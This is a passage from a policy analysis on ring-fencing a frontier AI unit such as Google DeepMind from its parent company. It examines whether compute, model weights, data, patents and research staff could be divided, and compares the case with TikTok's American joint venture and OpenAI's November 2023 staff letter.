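- **What would a government do in an emergency without a fence?** Officials and companies could rehearse one. If the officials found that they could stop a single model by order, without touching the rest of the group, a fence would add little. If they ended up shutting down half of Google's data centres, the case for preparing one would be much stronger.

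## Whether computing power can be divided

A frontier model needs many thousands of specialised chips to train it and to respond to users. At Google, the AI unit draws these chips from a fleet that also serves search, video and outside customers. Dividing the fleet is physically possible, because every chip sits in a particular building. But the businesses could no longer lend each other capacity as demand changed, and the AI unit would still need the parent's software, spare parts and engineers.

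### How one fleet serves many businesses

Google does most of its internal AI work on chips it designs itself, called tensor processing units (TPUs). *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) describes how the company runs the TPUs it keeps for internal work. Jobs that train models, answer users' requests as they arrive, or process large batches of requests that can wait all compete for the same chips. A program called the scheduler assigns each job to a set of chips.

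A training job can't start until all the chips it needs are free at the same time. They must also be wired together in the right pattern, so the scheduler sometimes has to stop other jobs to make room. Training jobs therefore save their progress at intervals in files called checkpoints. A job that stops can resume from its last checkpoint, but it loses any work done since then.

The scheduler rarely stops the largest jobs, because they take a long time to restart. Very small jobs usually finish before anything interrupts them, so most of the disruption affects medium-sized jobs. Even so, Wongpanich and colleagues found that jobs of every size had all their chips available more than 95 per cent of the time. Google may also leave some machines underused so that urgent work can start quickly.

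Over longer periods, managers decide how much computing power each business gets. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai told investors that he starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train frontier models, then plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud. He admitted that Cloud would have earned more if it could have met demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, described a different order to investors in January 2026, with new chips going first to the company's own products, then to research, and the remainder to cloud customers.

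Google DeepMind's priority for compute is a management decision, so Google could reverse it the day after a takeover. The amount of compute involved is also unclear. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in March that about half of the group's machine-learning compute in 2026, or slightly more, would go to Cloud, according to a transcript from Alphabet (2026). The company has not said how the other businesses divide the rest. Cloud's share is also tied to the AI unit's work. Pichai said in July that chips for most cloud customers mainly run Google's own models (Haranas (2026), in *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*).

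### What pooling saves

Ashkenazi called the ability to move capacity to where the company needs it "incredibly important". Suppose, for example, that customer services need 60 units of compute for half of each day and 30 for the other half. A pooled fleet of 80 units would leave research with 20 in the busy half and 50 in the quiet half, an average of 35.

Suppose the company splits the fleet but guarantees each side the same amount of work as under the pool. Services need 60 units of their own to cover the busy half of the day, and research needs 35. The total is 95, about 19 per cent more than the pool, and half of the services' chips are idle for the other half of the day.

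The saving depends on research being able to vary how much computing power it uses. If all the research is a single training run that can't pause, it can use only the 20 units that are free around the clock. To give it 35, the company would need 95 units even with a pool, so separate fleets would cost nothing extra.

Real research is a mixture. If F is the number of units that research must have without interruption, the pool needs to be:

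Pool = the larger of 80 and 60 + F

A pool of 80 is enough as long as F is 20 or less. If F is 30, the pool must grow to 90, and separate fleets need only about 6 per cent more than that. Pausing also wastes time. If the 30 extra units that research uses in the quiet half spend one hour in twelve reloading, research averages 33.75 units instead of 35. To match that average, separate fleets would need about 17 per cent more chips than the pool of 80.

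Google's scheduling suggests F is large for frontier training, since the scheduler avoids interrupting the biggest jobs. Those jobs also took up a growing share of the fleet over the year that Wongpanich and colleagues examined. Separation would then do little harm to the main training run and more to the smaller experiments around it. This evidence is indirect, because the paper does not report how much customer demand varies over a day. A service with users in every time zone might have much flatter demand than 60 and 30.

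Separation would be expensive even if it raised capital spending by only a small percentage. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 could reach $205 billion, so a 5 per cent increase would cost about $10 billion a year. About 60 per cent of the planned spending is for servers and the rest is for data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026).

Separate owners could still rent computing power to each other. In the example, the AI unit could own 20 units and rent the 30 that the services leave idle in the quiet half, so the two companies would need only 80 between them. But if the parent stopped renting them out, the AI unit would lose more than 40 per cent of its average compute. Fully separate fleets would avoid that risk but need 15 more units. A government might not want to pay for all 15, because it could inspect a model, or keep an existing one running, with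 far less compute than the AI unit uses to train new ones.

### Three ways to secure the unit's share

The AI unit could own its chips, share a service company with the rest of the group, or buy capacity from its parent under contract. Banks, utilities and cloud customers already use similar arrangements, but nobody seems to have worked out how they would apply to an AI ring-fence. The table shows how each would work on the first day of a takeover.

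| | Chips owned by the AI unit | Chips held by a service company | Capacity contract with the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state controls | The machines, and the buildings if the unit owns those too | The unit's right to a share of the fleet; the machines only if the order also covers the service company | The unit's rights under the contract |
| What the parent could switch off | Shared networks, software updates and deliveries of new chips | Nothing lawfully, but its managers may still have the passwords | Everything |
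| What it could degrade | Repairs and technical support | The unit's place in the queue, and the speed of repairs | The age of the chips, their location and the speed of repairs |
| What it could reprice | Support and future chips | Any charge that the contract does not fix | All capacity when the contract ends, or earlier if the terms allow |

The state has the most control if the unit owns its chips. Ideally the unit would own whole buildings, since a large training job needs chips with fast connections between them, and two companies in one building would have to share its power and cooling. The unit should own only the chips it uses for research. If it also owned the chips that run the parent's search engine, a government that wanted only the AI unit would also have to supply the parent's customers.

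A service company keeps most of the benefit of pooling computing power, and the British bank rules already allow one. However, the parent could more easily sabotage the unit without being noticed. Its managers could move the unit's jobs down the queue, causing them to be repeatedly interrupted, and blame heavy demand. The law would therefore have to fix the order of priority in advance and give a regulator access to the scheduler's records. Prices would be easier to settle, because Alphabet already divides infrastructure costs among its businesses by usage.

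A contract is the quickest arrangement to set up but also the easiest to break. A court could order the parent to restore the unit's computing power, but the unit might lose weeks of training first. A ban on cutting off the unit because of a takeover would help only if the regulator could tell a reprisal from a real shortage. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) gives an example of a real shortage, citing a Financial Times report that Google limited Meta's use of its models when demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta told its staff to use less. Meta was buying access to finished models rather than renting chips, but a supplier short of chips could ration either.

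Contract prices would also be harder to check than the size of the cloud computing market suggests. Ramzanali describes how cloud companies negotiate private discounts and credits with individual customers, so the published price may not be what an unrelated company of the same size would pay. A regulator would need to see the parent's contracts with other large customers.

A better contract would name particular buildings instead of promising a quantity of compute. It could also let a government-appointed manager take over the buildings if the parent failed to run them. Banks that lend to power stations often have a similar right, known as a step-in right. With that clause, the contract would come close to ownership while it lasted.

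The most practical arrangement is probably for the unit to own enough chips for the training it can't interrupt and rent the rest from a service company. In the example, it would own F units. That would protect the main training run from the parent, and the smaller experiments could still use idle capacity.

A government that only wanted to stop a model might prefer that the conglomerate's chips stay pooled. The scheduler's records show which job is running on which chips, so an official with access to them could have the operator stop one model's jobs without shutting down a building. But the official would have to rely on the job labels, and the parent company could restart the model under another name.

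### Starting with the new chips

A law could assign the AI unit part of each new computing site and leave machines that already work together in the shared pool. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), up from just over $50 billion in 2024. It plans to spend more in 2026 than in those two years combined. At that rate of spending, the unit could have a large fleet of its own chips within two or three years.

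New sites are also big enough to divide between companies. Meta has said that Hyperion, a data centre it is building in Louisiana, could eventually draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. One building on a site like that could hold an entire frontier training run.

The government would have to start early. Pichai said in October that Google's current supply reflects choices he made in 2024 and that the company plans two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). A law passed during a crisis could reassign chips Google already had or had ordered, but it could not increase the supply for some time.

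A separate AI unit would also need money for computing power. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier and 121 per cent of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The group raised $28.7 billion by issuing notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion by issuing shares. An AI unit without search advertising revenue would probably have to pay more to borrow, so the parent might need to buy the chips and transfer them to the unit. The parent would have reason to do this under a ring-fence but not after full separation.

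### What the unit would still need from its parent

A government that took over a building full of TPUs would own machines that only Google knows how to improve. Researchers' code has to pass through a compiler, which translates it into instructions for a particular chip. On one benchmark that Wongpanich and colleagues cite, Google's compiler, XLA, improved performance sevenfold. Each new generation of chips needs fresh tuning, and a change that speeds up one job can slow down another.

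The unit could still use the XLA compiler, because Google has published its code, but it would lose the people who tune it for the next chip. It would also have to replace company-wide systems such as Pathways, which coordinates a job across many chips and whose use across the fleet was growing quickly when the paper appeared. Google's AI software also depends on general storage and monitoring services in its data centres. If the parent controlled those services, it could stop a training run without interfering with the chips.

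These systems would be manageable if the unit had its own working copies, the source code and permission to change it. Copies taken on the day of a takeover would be much less useful, because nobody at the unit would have practised running them. The unit would also need engineers who know the site, because hardware failures are inevitable in a fleet this large, and finding one bad part among thousands of chips can hold up a whole training run. These engineers should work for the unit or the service company, so that the parent can't call them back.

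The chips themselves are becoming less of an obstacle. For years, outside customers could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported in July that Google now sells them for use on customers' own premises. Pichai has also mentioned a project with the investment company Blackstone to place TPUs in other data centres. Rijo reports that sales of complete TPU systems were contributing meaningfully to revenue growth by the third quarter.

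A company that sells these systems must also supply enough software and support for them to run outside its own buildings. A fenced AI unit could ask for the same package, so a separate TPU fleet is probably feasible, although the buyer would still depend on Google for repairs and next-generation TPUs. Separation would be easier for an AI unit at SpaceX, Meta or Microsoft, because these companies rely heavily on chips from Nvidia, which would have little reason to favor the parent over the unit.

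### Developers that rent their computers

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier while renting most of the computers they used. In October 2025 Anthropic, which also uses Amazon's chips, announced that it could use up to a million of Google's TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. OpenAI relied almost entirely on Microsoft at first and later added other suppliers, including Oracle.

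These cases suggest that a capacity contract could work, but the suppliers had reasons to keep their customers in business. Vipra and Korinek (2023) pointed out in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that all the companies developing the most advanced models had links to large technology companies. As investors, Microsoft and Alphabet would lose money if their customers failed. A parent that had just lost control of its AI unit might see the unit as a competitor and hope the takeover would go badly enough for the government to give the unit back.

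OpenAI and Anthropic also had years to arrange their supplies. Pichai said a new customer looking for capacity in 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get, according to EconoTimes. Google had leased short-term capacity elsewhere to help some of its customers. After a takeover, a government could not count on finding enough capacity on the market to replace the parent's data centres. It might commandeer capacity from other cloud companies, but they would have to take it from their own customers.

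Changing suppliers is also slow. Ramzanali notes that cloud services differ in their programming languages and technical interfaces, that large datasets take time to move, and that providers charge customers to take data out. Code written for TPUs would need work before it ran well on Nvidia's chips. The unit could prepare by always running some of its training with an outside supplier. This would cost more than using the parent's idle chips, but staff would learn what breaks when they move, and the unit would already have a contract it could expand.

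### A trial on separate machines

A regulator could answer some of these questions from records Google already has. The scheduler's logs would show how much compute each business uses from hour to hour, which research jobs pause, and how long they take to restart. The regulator could use these logs to estimate F, and then the number of extra chips that separate fleets would need.

Only a trial would show how much the unit depends on the rest of the group. For three months, Google DeepMind could do all its training and research on machines in a fixed set of buildings, with its own copy of the scheduler and no borrowed chips. Google's other engineers would lose access to those machines and could help only when asked in writing. Search and the other services would have to run without borrowing chips from research. In the final week, the parent would stop all updates and support, as it might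 after a hostile takeover.

The regulator would compare the speed of the work with earlier months and read the requests for help. If training slowed by only a few per cent and most requests were for spare parts, the unit could own its fleet and keep a stock of parts. If work stopped every time a Google-wide system changed, a service company would be safer until the unit had its own versions of those systems. Google would have an interest in a poor result, so the regulator would need its own access to the logs and engineers who could tell a real dependency from a staged one.

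## Whether data, model weights and intellectual property can be divided

Unlike a chip, a model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. A ring-fence modelled on the bank rules would therefore let the parent keep running the unit's best model after a takeover.

A government would still get the model for defence work but would have to share it. If its aim were to stop a dangerous model, it would have achieved almost nothing.

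Copying also makes part of the separation easier, because the unit and its parent can both keep most of the software they rely on, such as compilers, whereas a chip can go to only one of them. Separation is harder for things that only one side should have, mainly the strongest models, the means to retrain them, and people's private data.

### Keeping track of copies

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary inside a data centre, could copy it in under three minutes. No regulator seems to have written rules on copying for an AI ring-fence. The measures below draw on computer security, software licensing and the plans that foreign-owned defence contractors must file.

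The unit could keep a register of every copy of its frontier models, including the checkpoints saved during training, since a late checkpoint is a usable model. Each entry would give the copy's location, who can open it, and its hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file. An inspector could recalculate the hash of any listed copy, so false entries would be easy to catch. Missing entries would be harder to catch because changing a single weight changes the hash. If an engineer compressed the model or trained it further, a search for the original hash would not find the new version.

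The law could also limit where the weights are stored. If they stayed in buildings belonging to the unit or a service company, the parent's search engine would send questions and receive answers, as an outside customer does. Inspectors could check the network connections and cap the traffic leaving the building. At a research site with a cap of one megabyte a second, it would take 23 days to smuggle out two terabytes of weights. The cap would work less well at a site that serves the public. A billion answers a day, at two kilobytes each, also come to two terabytes, so a slow leak could go unnoticed in the normal traffic.

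Encrypting the model weights would help, because a stolen copy is useless without the key. But encryption may give a ring-fenced unit at Google less protection from its parent, which designs the chips that would have to decrypt the weights.

The parent would need a licence to use the unit's models in its products, and the licence could specify what happens in a takeover. For example, the parent might keep the right to run the current version in listed products for six months while it switched to another model. It would lose the right to copy the model, train it further or pass it on. A lawyer can check such terms in advance, but enforcing them still requires finding the copies of the model. The parent might also grant itself a permanent licence when it saw a takeover coming. The government would therefore need the power to freeze transfers early, as the Dutch government did at the chipmaker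 Nexperia in 2025.

Even a parent that never held the weights could recover much of the model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Google's products routinely produce an enormous number of such answers. The law could forbid the parent to train on them and require it to delete stored answers quickly. Inspectors could look for stored answers and examine the data used in the parent's large training runs. They could prove little from a finished model, because the public web now contains so much AI-generated text that one model can come to resemble another by accident. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models, but outsiders had no good way to judge the claim.

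Tracking computing power is probably the best way to check that such a division is being respected. A hidden copy of a model is of little use without chips to run it, and serving a frontier model to millions of people takes thousands of chips. An inspector with access to the parent company's compute scheduling records would have a fair chance of noticing a forbidden model in a public product, but would find it much harder to detect a small research team using the same model.

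### User data and licensed data

Google's other services hold people's searches, emails, locations and videos. The AI unit may use only some of this data, and ring-fencing would complicate even that use. If the unit became a separate company, giving it personal data would count as sharing the data with another business. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, both companies would need a legal ground for the transfer, and the new use would have to be compatible with Google's original purpose for collecting the data. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to get users' consent before combining personal data from its main services, so part of the boundary exists in Europe. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the limits there come mostly from the states and from companies' own promises.

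DeepMind has already faced a small version of this problem. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. Google later moved DeepMind's health team into Google itself. The hospitals had to agree to new contracts, and critics pointed out that DeepMind had promised never to connect the records with Google's accounts and services. Borders add to the difficulty, and DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 mention transfers of personal data between the EU and Britain as a possible source of new costs.

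After a takeover, a government would control the company receiving the data. The EU's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States in 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. European regulators would presumably be even less willing to accept transfers to a company that the US government ran. Many Americans would also object to their government acquiring their search histories without a warrant.

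Leaving raw personal data with the parent would be safer. The unit could run its filtering software on the parent's systems and take only finished training sets with personal details removed. It would then depend on the parent for new data but could keep using the sets it already had. This would not remove personal data from existing models, which can memorise parts of the text they were trained on.

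Whether a fenced unit can use licensed data depends on the contract. Google agreed in 2024 to pay for access to posts on the discussion site Reddit, reportedly about $60 million a year. Such contracts often forbid the customer to transfer its rights without consent, and some let the supplier cancel if control of the customer changes. A licence that covers Google "and its affiliates" would still cover a fenced unit, because the parent would still own it, but might stop covering the unit if a state took the unit's shares.

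The unit could ask for consent in advance, although suppliers would probably charge for it. Parliament solved the equivalent problem for banks by letting a court move all their contracts together, but an American court might struggle to impose a transfer on a foreign publisher. If a licence lapsed, the unit would have to delete the data and could not train its next model on it, though it might be able to keep using the models it had already trained, depending on the licence's wording.

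### Patents, trade secrets and models in use

Patents are the easiest assets to divide because a public register lists the owner of each one, but the AI unit is often not the owner. Google LLC, for example, holds the American patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In such cases, the unit would need a permanent licence that survived a takeover.

A government could do without a patent licence for its own purposes. American law lets it use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can only sue for compensation. Britain has a similar rule. These powers would cover defence work better than they would cover a chatbot that the seized unit kept selling to the public.

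Trade secrets are worth more to an AI developer and are harder to divide. They include the mixture of training data, the settings for a large training run and the results of failed experiments. No register lists them, and Google has long kept most of its code in one shared store that engineers across the company can search. Closing part of that store to the parent's engineers would be manageable, but there is no practical way to prove that none of them had kept a copy or to remove what they remember. However, staff forget details and methods go out of date, so a secret might lose its value to the parent within a year or two if the fence kept new ones from reaching it.

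Models already in use are also hard to divide because product teams adapt them. If Google's search team trains Gemini further on examples of good search results, the new version contains both the unit's work and the parent's. The unit could hold the combined weights while the parent owns the examples, which the parent could use to adapt a different model later. Engineers can sometimes store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. The parent could own and keep the adapters, although they are useless without the original model.

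Some copies of a model's weights cannot be recalled. Google puts small Gemini models on phones, installs larger ones on servers in customers' buildings, and has published the weights of its Gemma models. A register could list the customers' copies, and contracts could require customers to delete the weights on request, but neither would work for published weights that people have already downloaded.

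### Who pays for DeepMind's research, and who owns it

A new owner of DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Google bought in 2014, would get surprisingly little. The takeover itself looks easy because, according to the company's accounts, its entire share capital is one share with a face value of a hundredth of a penny.

Other Alphabet companies employ the company's whole workforce, and in 2024 they charged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs. It billed other Alphabet companies £1,325 million for research and development, its only source of turnover. This was about 19 per cent more than its administration expenses, because its fees include a profit margin. The group therefore pays for the research, and most of the money returns to other Alphabet companies through the charges for staff and related costs. Google LLC has also promised to support the company financially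 for at least a year from July 2025, when the directors signed the accounts.

The company had assets of £687 million at the end of 2024. Other Alphabet companies owed it £459 million of that, partly because it pools its cash with theirs, and nearly all the rest was tax it expected to get back. Its office furniture and fittings were worth £176,000, and its computers had no remaining book value. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy during the year, an average of about 0.85 megawatts. That is far too little to train a frontier model, so the training must happen in data centres belonging to other parts of the group.

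The accounts do not name the owner of the results. They describe the work as a service under agreements with other group companies, which receive the benefit as the company performs it. In contract research, the customer usually owns what it pays for, so Gemini and its patents most likely belong to Google LLC or another affiliate. The balance sheet is only weak evidence for this. Its sole intangible asset is £1.2 million of goodwill, the premium a company pays when it buys another business, but the company records all research spending as an expense in the year, so a model it had developed and owned would not appear there either.

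A regulator could determine whether the results belong to Google LLC by reading the service agreements. If they do, a British government that seized DeepMind Technologies would lack the right, the staff and the computers to run Gemini. The company's board would also be little help, because neither of its two directors in 2024, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, is among the unit's known research leaders.

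DeepMind has disclosed part of this dependence for years, warning in its 2023 accounts and later ones that its work would suffer if other group companies failed to attract and keep talented people. It added in the 2024 accounts that the merger with Google Brain had "no impact on the operations of the company". That merger transformed the AI unit, so the legal entity and the unit evidently now differ greatly.

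The unit probably does research for Google today for a fee and hands over the results. A ring-fence would have to reverse this, so that the unit owns the models, past and future, and licenses them to Google. The legal transfer could be completed in a few weeks, and the unit would then own assets that a government could take.

### TikTok's American business

The most important attempt to separate a technology company's data and algorithm from its owner concerns TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance. TikTok chooses each person's videos with a recommendation algorithm, a trained system that learns from what they watch, follow and comment on. American officials feared that China could use ByteDance to collect Americans' personal data or influence what they watched.

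ByteDance first proposed to ring-fence American users' TikTok data while keeping ownership of the app. Under this plan, called Project Texas, a U.S. subsidiary named TikTok U.S. Data Security would control the data, and the American software company Oracle would store it and inspect the app's code. The U.S. government rejected the plan because it did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that anyone could check so much constantly changing software.

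Congress then chose something closer to full separation. A law of April 2024 banned TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. The president also had to find that the sale ruled out any "operational relationship" between the American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump postponed enforcement five times that year while his administration arranged a deal.

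In December 2025, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told staff that ByteDance had signed binding agreements with Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, according to Caixin Global (2025). The deal closed in January 2026. The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, has a seven-member board and serves 200 million Americans, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026).

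The three main investors together hold 45 per cent of the venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors own nearly a third. About half of the venture therefore belongs to ByteDance or to affiliates of its investors, some of them American.

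| | American joint venture | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Controls it and stores it with Oracle | Has no permission to retrieve it directly |
| Recommendation algorithm | Uses it under licence and retrains it on American data | Owns the original |
| Content moderation | Sets the policies for American users | No formal role |
| Online shopping, advertising and marketing | No control | Runs them through its American subsidiaries |
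| Connection with TikTok in other countries | No control | Manages it |

Fortune (2026) reported that the result closely resembled Project Texas, the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier, and that it would still bring ByteDance meaningful revenue. The main difference is that Project Texas would have left ByteDance owning the whole business.

### Whether the venture is independent

A 2022 law banned from American government devices any version of TikTok that came from ByteDance or from "an entity owned by ByteDance". In July 2026 the Justice Department advised the White House that the venture was independent enough from ByteDance for the ban no longer to apply. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), ByteDance doesn't "own" the venture because it lacks a controlling stake. The office also argued that ByteDance is no longer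 the app's developer, because the venture is retraining and updating the app's most important component. Vought (2026) lifted the ban in August in *Rescission of M-23-13*.

Much of that opinion rests on a letter from the venture's own general counsel, who states that ByteDance's systems and staff may not directly access the American data and that outside experts audit the venture's security. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that different facts could cast doubt on its reading of the law. It did not discuss the licence for the algorithm or the advertising business that ByteDance kept, and it assumed, as the president had found, that no operational relationship remained.

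Tan, Reid and Doe (2026) dispute that finding. In *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, they asked a federal appeals court to make the government withdraw its approval of the deal. They argue that licensing the algorithm is the cooperation Congress prohibited, and they object that Chew, who still runs ByteDance's global TikTok business, sits on the venture's board. With help from "John Doe", a former employee who fears retaliation by China, the petition alleges that the two businesses still share software, AI models, lawyers and personnel managers, and that ByteDance staff ask for and get aggregated data about American users.

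The people making these allegations have money at stake. Tan and Reid own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, and Doe lost his job in the separation and holds ByteDance stock. The claim about aggregated data could still be true without contradicting the general counsel's letter, because a ban on direct access does not stop the venture's staff from preparing a summary and sending it over.

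Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the legal reasoning because ByteDance still owns part of the company. A senator called the decision "deeply concerning" (Combs, 2026, *Senator says US DOJ's TikTok decision is 'deeply concerning'*). On 15 December, members of Congress are due to question TikTok about Chinese influence on the algorithm. TikTok pulled out of a similar session in August, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), which relays a report by the American news site of that name.

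### How far the comparison with TikTok goes

TikTok's history suggests that user data can be divided. The company put the records of its 200 million US users in another company's cloud and barred its former owner, at least formally, from retrieving them. An AI ring-fence could use a similar arrangement, with an outside cloud company holding the most sensitive files.

The TikTok case suggests that forcing a parent company to give up its most valuable asset is difficult. ByteDance kept the algorithm despite a ban, enormous potential penalties and a defeat in the Supreme Court. Alphabet would have at least as much bargaining power over Gemini, and far more political support in Washington. A government that wanted an AI unit to own its models would have to write that requirement into law and leave the president little room to accept a licence instead.

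Accepting the argument that retraining an algorithm gives it a new developer would set a dangerous precedent for AI. A parent company could train its leftover copy of a model for a few more weeks and claim the result as its own. An AI law would have to cover any model built from the unit's weights, however much it had changed. The law should also give inspectors access to both companies' systems, so that the government would not have to rely on a letter from one company's lawyer.

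The comparison with TikTok fails because that deal was not meant to stop ByteDance from keeping a copy of the algorithm. The US government wanted to protect the American version of the app from interference, and it didn't mind that ByteDance went on using the same algorithm in other countries. A government trying to stop a dangerous model could not succeed if the parent company kept a copy.

ByteDance owns TikTok's algorithm and licenses it to the fenced American company, whereas a fenced AI unit would own the model and license it to its parent. This would put the unit in a stronger position than TikTok's American venture, because it could refuse to supply the next version. At the present rate of progress, a parent with an old copy would fall behind within months unless it could train a successor itself. To do that it would need researchers as well as weights, and many of the researchers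 who could train one might prefer to stay with the parent.

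## Whether the staff would stay

A government that took over an AI unit would need its researchers as much as the parent company would. A court can order a company to hand over chips, files and patents, but researchers can resign, and much of what a developer knows about training models is in their heads. A ring-fence therefore secures staff less well than anything else the unit has.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

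In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, an engineer who spent a few years at a frontier developer, writes that such a company has no recipe like a steel mill's. Some experiments succeed for reasons nobody understands. When training runs disappoint, the staff have to work out why. They choose important settings under time pressure, partly by feel. A government-appointed manager would get the code and the records but might not know which results to trust.

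Few people have this judgement, and they can't easily replace one another because each knows a narrow field. jhallard guesses that a researcher in the top 1 per cent may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile. Hiring top researchers is not enough, though. Meta recruited some from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages of tens of millions of dollars, but it had still not caught up with the leading labs when jhallard wrote.

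According to one insider, many of the most valuable researchers are already rich and care more about the work and its purpose than about another million dollars, so they can afford to leave. People do leave even when nobody is threatening a takeover. Axios reported in August 2026 that several top researchers, including one of Gemini's leaders, had left Google for competing developers.

### Ties to the parent

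The most basic tie between staff and a unit is the employment contract. Staff at DeepMind Technologies have contracts with other Alphabet companies, so ring-fencing the unit would first require moving those contracts into it.

Pay ties staff to the parent company more strongly. Large technology companies pay senior engineers partly in the parent's shares, which arrive in instalments over several years. Suppose a researcher at Google DeepMind is due $4 million of Alphabet shares over the next four years. If a state took over the unit, she would no longer work for an Alphabet company and, depending on the terms of the share plan, could lose the shares she had not yet received. She could protect the money by moving to another job at Google before the takeover.

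Foreign researchers also need visas, and an American H-1B work visa covers a job with a particular employer. A company that takes over a business can usually take over the sponsorship if it is ready to do so. jhallard notes that a government could use visas to steer researchers towards its preferred developers, and warns that this might do more damage than seizing computers. If the unit took on classified work, security clearance requirements would exclude many of its foreign staff anyway.

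Other people work for the unit without belonging to it. Under a secondment, someone works for one company while another still employs them and can call them back. At Google, the engineers who tune the compiler or repair the chips serve search and cloud customers as well as the AI unit. A law could assign each of them to the business where they spent most of their time in the year before the law was announced. If the period ran past the announcement, the parent could rearrange the work to keep its best people.

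### Laws that move staff with a business

In Britain, the *Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006* (TUPE) would govern much of the process of moving staff into a ring-fenced unit. When a business or part of one passes to a new employer and keeps its identity, the contracts of the people assigned to it pass too, as if the new employer had signed them. If an employer dismisses someone mainly because of the transfer, the dismissal is unfair.

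The regulations apply to a business in the United Kingdom, including any of its staff who normally work abroad. They would cover DeepMind's London operation but probably not its teams in California. They exclude people assigned to the business only temporarily, so an engineer on loan would stay with the parent.

Employees can refuse to move, but objecting ends their employment. The law does not normally treat this as a dismissal, so they have little prospect of compensation. However, an appeal tribunal has confirmed that employees who object because the move would substantially worsen their working conditions can still claim to have been dismissed, according to *United Kingdom*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Baker McKenzie. A researcher who lost valuable share grants might try the same argument.

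TUPE would be much less useful on the day of a takeover. If the state took the unit's shares, the employer would still be the same company, so no contracts would need to be transferred, but everyone could still give notice.

The United States has no general equivalent. Some states and cities protect particular groups, such as grocery workers, when a business changes hands, but a researcher would ordinarily move to the new company only by accepting a job there, and the parent could make a better offer at the same time.

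### Limits on joining a competitor

An employer might try to hold people with a non-compete clause, which bars them from joining or starting a competing business for some time after they leave. California, where much of the industry is based, bans these clauses. British courts enforce one only if the employer can show it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting around six months. Courts are likely to accept a clause longer than a year only in exceptional cases.

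The department is considering a complete ban on non-compete clauses, a time limit, a ban below a certain salary, or a combination of these. The competition authority, the CMA (2026), favours a ban for lower earners and a time limit for everyone else. Most frontier researchers would earn too much to be covered by that ban, so the unit could probably still stop them from joining a competitor for a few months.

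A ring-fenced unit would mainly want to stop its staff from going back to the parent, but TUPE would make this difficult. An existing non-compete clause moves with the employee, but a new one added mainly because of the transfer would usually be void. If a researcher objected to the move, none of the rights in her contract would pass to the unit, so Google could rehire her the next day. Parliament would have to write an exception to TUPE to change this.

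### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to come.

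Microsoft had prepared to carry out the offer. Testimony in a 2026 trial revealed that, by the morning after the dismissal, it had set up a subsidiary ready to hire the staff and take on their equity stakes. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI co-founder put the cost at about $25 billion, while The American Bazaar attributes a similar figure to Microsoft. If everyone had moved, the cost would have been more than $32 million per employee.

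Altman was back within five days, so nobody had to carry out the threat to resign. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, especially when nearly all your colleagues have signed, and some of the directors were willing to test how many people would leave. The letter is better evidence of how quickly employees can unite behind a leader when a rich company is ready to hire them than of how many would have left.

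After a takeover, the parent would be in Microsoft's position, with money, computers and perhaps a copy of the model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, boasted in 2023, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Loyalty to a leader could also help the government, because if the head of the unit agreed to stay, many of the staff might too.

### Hiring a company without buying it

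Since 2024, large technology companies have repeatedly hired a start-up's most important people and licensed its technology without buying the company. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, calls such a deal "practically an acquisition". Because the buyer does not take control of the start-up, it avoids the American antitrust review and waiting period that a large merger would require.

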